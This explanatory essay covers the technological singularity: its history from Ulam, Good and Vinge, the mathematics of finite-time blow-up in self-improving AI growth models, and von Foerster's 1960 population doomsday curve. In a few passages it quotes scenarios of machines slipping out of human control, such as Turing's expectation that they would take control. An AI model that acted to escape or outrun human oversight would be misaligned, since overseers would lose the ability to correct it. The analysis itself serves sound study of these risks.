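# The technological singularity: what the word means in mathematics, computing and society, and whether self-improving AI would run away

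## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which people can no longer foresee or steer what happens, because machines have surpassed human intelligence or technology is changing too fast. In the best-known version, the cause is a machine that can design a better machine, which then designs a better one still. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s without settling on a single definition. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, ranging from accelerating technology in general to progress that literally becomes infinite, and noted that many writers use several at once.

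The question is practical in late 2026 because AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Some of those companies also aim to have an AI system do much of the work of designing its successor. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they both hope and fear that this could radically speed up AI progress.

### Three texts

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design early electronic computers, died in February 1957. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase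 that does not mention thinking machines or show which of the two men said what.

Both men knew the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well-behaved. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because its size grows without limit as x approaches 0. The absolute value of x has a milder one at the same place, where its value is zero but its graph has a corner and so no definite slope. "Essential singularity" is a technical term for an especially wild case, such as e^(1/z) at z = 0 for complex numbers z. In any region around that point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex value. One sentence in an obituary is not enough to tell whether von Neumann meant anything so exact. On the following page, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which is how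 mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first know it. Analytic continuation cannot pass through a singular point.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought self-improving machines into the discussion. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", which he defined in a note as far faster than had ever happened before in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

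Three years later, Good gave the argument the form that most people now quote. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) began by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could produce successors superior to itself. Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human beings far behind. After building the first such machine, he added, people would never need to invent anything again, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sandberg's quotation of the passage stops just before this proviso, but Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that made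 the word "singularity" famous. Good's argument describes a process without giving an equation or a doubling time, and each of its premises is open to dispute.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, writing that the transition would be as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. It was partly a problem for him as a writer, because he thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war in between to slow technological progress.

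Vinge's 1993 essay began as a talk for a NASA symposium. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. Progress driven by such intelligence would be much faster, and he saw no reason why it would not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. From the human point of view this would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He quoted Ulam's sentence as a precursor, but took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

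Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, later explained his choice of the word with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily" one where anything becomes infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traced the term to black holes rather than mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's notes, where the mathematical analogy comes first. On either account, Vinge was not predicting an infinity when he named the technological singularity.

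### The basic terms

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns to it as an input. For example, interest on savings is added to the balance, so the next year's interest is larger. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought distinguished three such loops for AI. AI systems could improve the software of later AI systems, the technology of the chips they run on, or the production of those chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round requires training a new model, whereas expanding chip production requires building factories.

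Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow exponentially, that is, by the same percentage in every period. Their doubling time is therefore constant, at about 35 years for a rate of 2 per cent a year. Exponential growth can be slower than the word suggests in ordinary speech. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculated that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that one doubling every two years takes twenty. Exponential growth accelerates in the sense that the amount added each year keeps rising, but the quantity is finite at every date. Some writers on the singularity mean a much stronger kind of acceleration, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising. In certain models, this makes the quantity infinite at a definite date.

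Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is well above that level, and Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine is an early definition of it. Advocates differ on how far above. Among the examples Thorstad collected, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, which assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where such multiples make sense. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

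Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, including their own successors, so that each round can make the next more effective. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, a dramatic speed-up in which years of advances in AI happen in months or less. Like Good's "explosive" science, it is fast compared with the past, but it doesn't require anything to become infinite.

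### Four claims in one phrase

Vinge's phrase and the sentences around it combine four claims: growth follows a certain curve, machines improve machines, each improvement helps to bring about the next, and people lose the ability to predict or control the outcome.

The claim about the curve is mathematical. In this exact sense, a modelled quantity has a singularity at a given date if it passes every finite level before that date. The claims about machines improving machines, and about that improvement sustaining itself, are computational. They concern programs, chips and research, and measurements can bear on them. The claim about prediction and control is social, because it compares the speed of change with what people and institutions can manage. Alan Turing made a version of it in 1951, before anyone used "singularity" in this way. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our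 feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Vinge's essay also uses "exponential" loosely, to cover two patterns of growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the doubling time would shrink if more intelligent successors arrived at shorter and shorter intervals.

A quantity can grow exponentially without machines driving the growth. The capacity of computer chips, for example, doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, pointed out that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry made up the difference with enormous increases in labour and capital. Engineers used computers to design the chips, so machines contributed,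 but more and more human effort sustained the doublings.

Machines can improve machines without causing explosive growth. One of Ord's early examples is an AI system that in 2022 found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Suppose a discovery like this makes the next system ten units faster, that system's own discovery adds five units to its successor, the next discovery adds two and a half, and so on. Each system is faster than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds twenty units.

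A process that feeds on itself can also be predictable. A saver can calculate a balance under compound interest to the penny, decades ahead, and can close the account at any time. Some people expect technology as a whole to be similarly predictable. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a school of "accelerating change", whose chief advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its boldest claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones, including the creation of AI, with fair precision. This contradicts the boldest claim of Vinge's school, that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky also observed that extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of such minds, conflicts with the idea of an intelligence explosion, because minds running at the speed of transistors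 would not keep to the pace set by human engineers.

Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg described a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence follows the straight line Y(t) = a + bt, starting very low and gaining the same amount every year. People hardly notice the gains while the machines are far below them. When the machines cross the fairly narrow range of human intelligence, it looks like a sudden leap, but they keep improving at the same rate. Whether people would also lose control is a separate question, and the answer does not depend on a doubling time.

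Eden thought the parts were more closely connected than this. After years of organising conferences and editing a volume of essays on the subject, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity, meaning a break in human history. This fairly describes what advocates expect to happen together, but it does not show that any one of the three leads to the others. Eden himself discussed the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the break, because he considers this step no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones.

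Evidence for or against one of these claims may not apply to the others. The objection that nothing in the physical world grows to infinity applies only to the literal mathematical claim, which Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find plausible. The share of code that AI now writes shows that machines are helping to improve machines, but it does not yet show that the gains sustain themselves.

People in the AI industry now mostly use the word in its social sense. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, includes a piece of fiction about what a "positive singularity" might look like. The word "positive" would make little sense for a curve going to infinity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, and described the transition as part of a single exponential with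 no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

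## When a growing quantity reaches infinity in finite time

A single equation shows when growth reaches infinity by a definite date and when it stays finite. Let A be a growing quantity, such as the capability of AI systems on some agreed scale, and let dA/dt be its rate of change, the amount it gains per year. When growth feeds on itself, dA/dt depends on A, and economists usually write this dependence as a power law:

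dA/dt = kA^p

The positive constant k scales the rate of change, and the growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A doubles the rate of change if p is 1, quadruples it if p is 2, and raises it by about 40 per cent if p is ½. Ord, who writes r for this exponent, starts from the same equation in his analysis of AI systems that improve AI systems. Economists have also used equations of this kind to model population growth over the very long run.

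### Solving the power law

With p = 1, the solution is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. If A₀ = 1 and k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693 a year, A doubles every year and reaches 1,024 after ten years.

With p = 2, it is easier to follow the reciprocal, 1/A. During a short time h, A rises by about kA²h. A line of algebra shows that 1/A then falls by kh/(1 + kAh), which is practically kh when h is small. A has dropped out of the answer, so however large A has become, its reciprocal falls by k every year:

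1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

The right-hand side is a straight line sloping downwards, and it reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀). As the reciprocal shrinks to zero, A passes every finite level. With the same A₀ and k as before, this happens after 1.44 years. It is hard to foresee from the early part of the curve, where the first doubling takes about 0.72 years, compared with one year for the exponential. A passes a thousand 13 hours before it becomes infinite, and a million 45 seconds before.

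The same method works for every p above 1, with A^(p−1) in place of A. The reciprocal of A^(p−1) falls at a steady (p − 1)k a year and reaches zero at the blow-up date

t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

The percentage growth rate at the start is kA₀^(p−1), so the time to reach infinity is 1/(p − 1) divided by that rate. A quantity that starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, with p = 1.5, reaches infinity in twenty years.

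When p is below 1, feedback is too weak to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. With p = 0, A rises in a straight line. With p = ½, the square root of A rises in a straight line, so A grows roughly as the square of time. The table compares several exponents, all with A₀ = 1 and k = 0.693, so that every curve starts at the same growth rate.

| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 10 years | Blow-up date |
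|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 7.9 | none |
| ½ | 1.81 | 19.9 | none |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1,024 | none |
| 1.01 | 2.00 | about 1,320 | 144 years |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | about 135,000 | 14.4 years |
| 2 | 3.26 | – | 1.44 years |

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through exponents of the form (n + 1)/n. With k and A₀ both equal to 1, the blow-up comes at t = n. As n increases, the exponent gets closer to 1 and the singularity comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. Moravec had not expected an exponent as low as 2 to produce a singularity.

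Vinge's "exponential runaway", taken literally, therefore has no blow-up date. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) by comparing 1/(1 − t) with 2^t. The slope of the first grows without bound as t approaches 1, while the slope of the second is finite everywhere. An exponential curve has no other special date either. In the example above, A grows 1,024-fold over any ten years, and the curve looks equally steep from every point if one rescales the axis. Walsh still defined the technological singularity as exponential growth in machine intelligence, because many of its proponents claim no more than that, so his arguments against it address a much weaker claim than a blow-up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that people commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid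 take-off, including exponential ones, although only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity.

### The general condition for a blow-up

The last part of that note is slightly too narrow, because the power law is only one possible form of feedback. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive as A rises. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb all the way from A₀ to infinity is the sum of these small times, which mathematicians write as an integral:

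t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses its older name, the Osgood condition.

Whether the quantity reaches infinity in finite time depends on how long its doublings take. If p = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many of them take forever. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the quantity has twice as far to grow but grows four times as fast. In the worked example, the doublings take 0.72 years, 0.36 years, 0.18 years and so on, which add up to 1.44 years. For any p above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite.

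If successive doublings take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet the total time is infinite. This is because the third and fourth terms add up to more than ½, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. This slowly diverging sum is called the harmonic series, and the equation dA/dt = kA log A produces almost exactly this pattern of doubling times.

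The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. With k = 0.693 and a starting value of 2, A reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and about 4.3 billion after five. After ten years it has 309 digits. This double exponential eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also reserves the word "singularity" for blow-up in finite time and treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as a separate case.

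Moravec found nearly the same function by trying growth "a smidge" faster than linear feedback. He used x(1 + log x), which gives a double exponential without a singularity, and found that squaring the logarithm brought the singularity back. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, multiplying by one more nested logarithm gives a quadruple one, and so on indefinitely. None of these has a singularity, but raising the last factor in any of the products to a power even slightly above 1 produces one.

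Not every blow-up follows a hyperbola. Ord's list of growth rates includes f(A) = A(log A)², whose curve rises faster than any hyperbola as it approaches infinity, and f(A) = e^A, whose curve rises more slowly than any hyperbola but still gets there in finite time. A millionth of a year (about half a minute) before both become infinite, a quantity governed by dA/dt = A² has reached a million, while one governed by dA/dt = e^A has reached only about 14.

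For continuous growth, the zone between exponential growth and blow-up seems narrow, so the power law's sharp division between p above and below 1 is a fair approximation. If the power law is right and p could be anything, the chance that p is exactly 1 is negligible, and growth at a rate proportional to A log A looks like a similarly unlikely case. Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on assuming a power law, and he offers a mechanism that would give A log A directly. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, their combined output is proportional to A log A. Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, partly because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Although he is the best-known advocate of the singularity, he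 thought a mathematical one unlikely. Ord concedes that the intermediate zone is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push a real process out of it.

### Improvement in separate steps

Everything so far assumes that each gain, however small, immediately starts producing further gains, but in AI development there is a delay. Training a model takes weeks or months, and a better training method helps with the next round of research only after somebody has used it to make a better model. Ord compares this with the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough, but in AI research they may last months or years.

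Suppose that A increases by A² at each step, the step-by-step counterpart of p = 2. Starting from 1 and taking one step a year, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² would have reached infinity after one year, but this process never will, because by any given date it has taken a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount. Even if A increased by e^A at each step, growing as a tower of exponentials with one more level every year, it would still be finite at every date.

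The time it takes to go once around the loop therefore matters in its own right. Ord calls it the generation time, by analogy with the average interval between one infection and the next in the spread of a disease. It is easily confused with the doubling time, which also depends on how much A grows in each round. In the example above, the generation time is always one year. In the fifth year A grows about 1,800-fold, or nearly eleven doublings, so its doubling time has dropped to about five weeks. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero without producing a singularity.

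If the generation time itself shrinks, infinitely many steps may fit into a finite period. Ord proves a theorem about exactly when a step-by-step process blows up. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the generation times, and consider the gains in A at each step. There is a finite-time singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many tasks.
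- The gains have an infinite sum, so that A eventually passes every level. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can rise by no more than that total, however many steps there are. If the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many steps finish before a certain date, and A exceeds every finite level before then.

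Meeting one condition, by however much, does not make up for failing the other. The series of improvements worth ten units, five, two and a half and so on fails the second, because its total would stay below twenty units even if all the steps took place in an afternoon. Ord gives a more surprising pair of examples, in which a tiny change in how fast the steps shorten outweighs an enormous difference in what each step achieves. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This improvement is extremely fast, but the step times form the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The gains still add up to infinity, but the step times add up to about 101 years, so A reaches infinity within that time.

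In the continuous equation, a singularity seems to come from ever larger improvements. When each round of improvement takes time, it comes almost entirely from ever shorter rounds, and growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time becomes normal rather than exceptional.

### Solomonoff and Moravec on computers that speed up computers

The first mathematical model of an AI singularity already included shrinking time intervals. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, considered what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned that if an artificial research community as large as the human one joined the work, the halving time would fall to two years.

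His model has two equations. In the first, the research community grows at a rate equal to annual spending on it times the computing power a dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size. Together they give a growth rate that depends on the square of the community's size, so for large communities the model behaves like the power law with p = 2. The community reaches infinite size at any positive level of spending. This takes about four and a half years if each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. It takes about 11 years at a tenth of that spending, and between 21 and 22 at a hundredth. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing rather than more money.

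Ord reduces the idea to a simpler series. Suppose that AI systems supply all the labour needed to double computing speed, and that the first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year and the fourth three months. The sum is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After three years and nine months, speed has increased 16-fold, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all fall in the last three months. Both of Ord's conditions hold, since the doubling times have a finite sum and each doubling adds more than the last. The continuous equation gives the same pattern of doublings for p = 2.

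This version assumes that every generation of machines is twice as fast as the one before. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how much weaker the assumption could be and still produce a singularity. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people working at a steady pace produce all the knowledge, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce it, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity in finite time. He thought the multiplying assumption "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete or dilute their effect. When he weakened it so that total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, there was still a singularity, but when computing power grew in simple proportion to knowledge, the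 result was ordinary exponential growth.

Generations of machines illustrate the result. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The design times are then 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. This is twice the harmonic series, so the sum is infinite. More than 12,000 generations would be completed in twenty years, but there would be no singularity. The exact boundary between a finite and an infinite sum lies just above n, at the same ladder of nested logarithms as before.

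Both models work only if labour is the only thing that takes time. Doubling the speed of AI researchers doesn't double the speed of the factories that make the chips, and new generations of chips have also needed more researchers and more capital than the ones before. Ord counts these among the obstacles that make the scheme impractical, but values it as a clear example of an explosion driven by rounds that get shorter.

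### A minimum step time

Suppose some part of the loop takes at least a month, however much intelligence is applied to it. Then at most twelve rounds fit into a year, so only finitely many can happen before any given date, and the Zeno condition fails. A minimum of a minute, or even a microsecond, would also rule out a singularity.

A minimum doubling time would not rule out very fast growth. Suppose the doublings last two years, one year, half a year and so on, but none can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month, so growth becomes an ordinary exponential. At the end of the fourth year, when the original series reaches infinity, speed has increased only 64-fold. It then increases about 4,000-fold every year, and by the end of the sixth year it has increased more than a billionfold.

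A minimum step time leads to exponential growth only if each round improves A by a fixed percentage. Li and colleagues studied a case in which the gains themselves keep growing. In their model, today's research depends on the AI systems available a fixed time ago, because new ideas take time to reach deployed systems. They proved that any such delay, however short, prevents a blow-up. With a three-month delay, for example, progress over the next three months depends on systems that already exist, so it is finite, and the same is then true of each following three-month period. Growth is still double exponential. With that delay and one published estimate of the returns to AI research, the number of doublings achieved so far doubles about every 6.4 months. Li and colleagues note that their result does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous form of feedback.

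That exception is the weakest point in the case against a blow-up. AI development contains many loops at once, and some are very short. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades and designing a better initial training run takes months, but redesigning a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and organise its work, can take seconds. He thinks the fast loops could not sustain the process on their own, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some improvements, but will probably run out of them unless the model changes too. This is an engineering judgement, not a theorem, and an unbroken run of large gains from a loop lasting seconds would count against it. Even such a loop has a minimum duration, so the process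 would still be finite at every date.

Ord uses these ideas to sketch how an intelligence explosion might unfold. At first human researchers drive progress and capability grows exponentially. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential and a hyperbola might fit it well. Then the generation time approaches its floor and growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential. Finally capability nears some ceiling and the curve flattens into an S. The sketch assumes that each round brings a fixed proportional gain until close to the ceiling, an assumption Ord calls plausible but doesn't establish. If each round brought only a fixed amount, the steep exponential would be a steep straight line.

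He does not present the absence of a singularity as reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, there would be a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Why a stretch of data cannot settle the matter

Whether a quantity blows up depends on how it grows over the whole range from its starting level to infinity, and measurements cover only part of that range. Two processes could both follow dA/dt = A² until A reaches a million, after which the first continues in the same way and the second follows dA/dt = A. Their measurements below a million would be identical, but only the first process has a singularity. A process can also look exponential for as long as anyone has watched it and blow up later because its feedback strengthens.

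Rising growth rates are not enough to identify a singularity either. Suppose that AI capability, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord points out that if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows approximately as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A is then roughly 1,300 times larger after a year and about three trillion times larger after two, but it is finite at every date. Someone who assumes a power law will still infer from the rising rates that p is above 1 and calculate a blow-up date.

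A process heading for a blow-up can look ordinary until late. In Moravec's most realistic case, people work at a steady pace and computers gradually come to add more to the growth of knowledge than people do. If computers double in speed every two years at the start, their speed is still within 1 per cent of a plain exponential about 14 years before the blow-up, and the gap is about 5 per cent 9 years before it. These times are proportional to the initial doubling time. Few measures of AI progress could detect a deviation that small.

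Near the boundary, small errors in p have large consequences. In the table above, exponents of 1 and 1.01 give values after ten years that differ by less than a third, although one curve reaches infinity and the other does not. Randomness in when improvements arrive makes the two cases even harder to distinguish. A local estimate of p above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it. Ord recommends also looking at how the estimate changes over time, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training. This would be more informative than another growth rate, because generation times that stopped falling would be direct evidence against a singularity, whatever the capability curve looked like.

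### What the infinity stands for

Ord is not sure that anyone who builds these models expects the quantity to become infinite. The choice of scale may create exceptions, since the average time between a system's failures becomes infinite if the system stops failing. Otherwise, modellers assume the equation stops describing the real process by the blow-up date. Physicists often interpret singularities in their theories similarly, as signs that something missing from the theory takes over before that point.

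Exponential models have a similar limitation, but people still use them. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until food or space runs out. Subtracting a term from the exponential equation, to give dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, leaves the early curve almost unchanged but makes A level off at K. A hyperbolic model can carry a similar correction, and Genewein and colleagues expect that in finite systems such frictions typically slow growth long before the singularity, bending the curve into an S. The timing of this slowdown matters. If the ceiling is many powers of ten above the starting level, the hyperbola might describe most of the rise even if it fits for only a few years.

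A working paper of September 2026 by Alan Chan and others, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, shows how such a model can be useful even though it reaches infinity. According to Li and colleagues, the paper assumes that the quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, then take about 17 months. Infinitely many further doublings would add less than two months. Chan and colleagues use the 17-month figure and regard the "infinite progress in finite time" that follows as the point where the model breaks down.

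Solomonoff had taken the same view in 1985. He wrote that infinities of this kind in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. Though "infinity is a bit high", he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before his blow-up date. In his equations, even that growth requires computing costs to fall much faster than they had before. The community reaches a hundred times its initial size only about six weeks before the infinity, by which time a dollar has to buy more than 8,000 times as much computing as it did 11 years earlier. At the old pace of one halving in cost every four years, it would buy about seven times as much.

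## Singularity dates read off historical trends

Several writers have fitted a curve to historical data and extended it to predict a singularity date. The oldest well-known example is *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The population on that day was a little over 8 billion.

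### The 1960 population equation

The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They started from the standard models of animal populations, in which crowding reduces what each individual adds to growth until the population levels off, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles.

They thought people might be different because people communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions until, in game-theory terms, the whole population acts like a single player against nature. A larger population could then protect its members better and improve their living conditions, so births minus deaths per person would rise as the population grew, instead of falling.

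They assumed that the contribution per person is a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the power law of the previous section with a growth exponent p of 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for any positive k, so there is a blow-up date. To find it, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed to copy another, and looked for the closest fit:

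N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 per cent. A k of 0.99 makes p about 2.01, so the percentage growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The fit also seemed stable, since by their reckoning Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended into the past, however, the curve gave an absurd population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

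| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The actual population figures up to 1990 come from Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are United Nations estimates. The population stayed above the formula's prediction for thirty years after the paper appeared, but its growth rate fell below the formula's sooner. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0 per cent a year, against 1.6 per cent for the formula. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9 per cent. In the 1980s the formula's rate rose to 2.4 per cent, while actual growth slipped to 1.8. In 1990 the population was still 6 per cent above the doomsday curve, although its growth rate had peaked two decades earlier.

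The choice of a particular Friday was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Even with the blow-up moved to the end of that margin, in 2032, the forecast for 2025 is about 25 billion people, three times the true number.

Von Foerster and colleagues' serious purpose was to provoke an argument about population control. They wrote that technology had always kept up with population growth, so people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just above two children. Families have since become smaller, mostly without such a mechanism.

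### Why the curve held, and which link broke

The economist Kremer supplied a mechanism that produces the same curve. More people have more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Better technology gets more food from the same land. In a poor society, the extra food lets the population grow until income per person falls back to the level at which births just replace deaths.

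Suppose that everyone is equally inventive and that each idea raises output by a fixed percentage. The percentage growth rates of technology and population are then both proportional to the population, which again means p = 2. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount to technology, p falls only to about 1.67, which is still enough for a blow-up.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and differences in population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. The ancient figures are rough, and wars and plagues interrupted the pattern. Growth was zero or negative for much of the period from 1200 to 1400, which included the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

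His other test compared separate regions instead of fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. When contact resumed after 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the regions' order of size, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The sample is small, and the simplest version of the model predicts a population density in the Americas only about a sixth of the estimated figure. But the ranking is evidence for the mechanism, which a close fit to a single series could not provide.

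The 1960 fit established that world population had not grown at a constant percentage rate, so any explanation of its history had to include some kind of acceleration. The fit could not show whether the causes of that acceleration would continue to operate.

They did not, because richer families had fewer children. At low incomes, more income had meant more surviving children. At higher incomes, parents' time was worth more, education mattered more, and women could earn more outside the home. In Kremer's fuller model, as the population grows, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so income per person rises, and beyond a certain income population growth declines. People still had ideas that raised output, but the extra output went into higher living standards instead of more people.

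The curve would have failed before 2026 even without this change. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the blow-up. From 2000 the population would have had to double within 13½ years, less than a human generation, and from 2025 within a single year. Children take a certain time to grow up, however rich or well organised their society is, and in Ord's analysis a minimum step time like this rules out a singularity.

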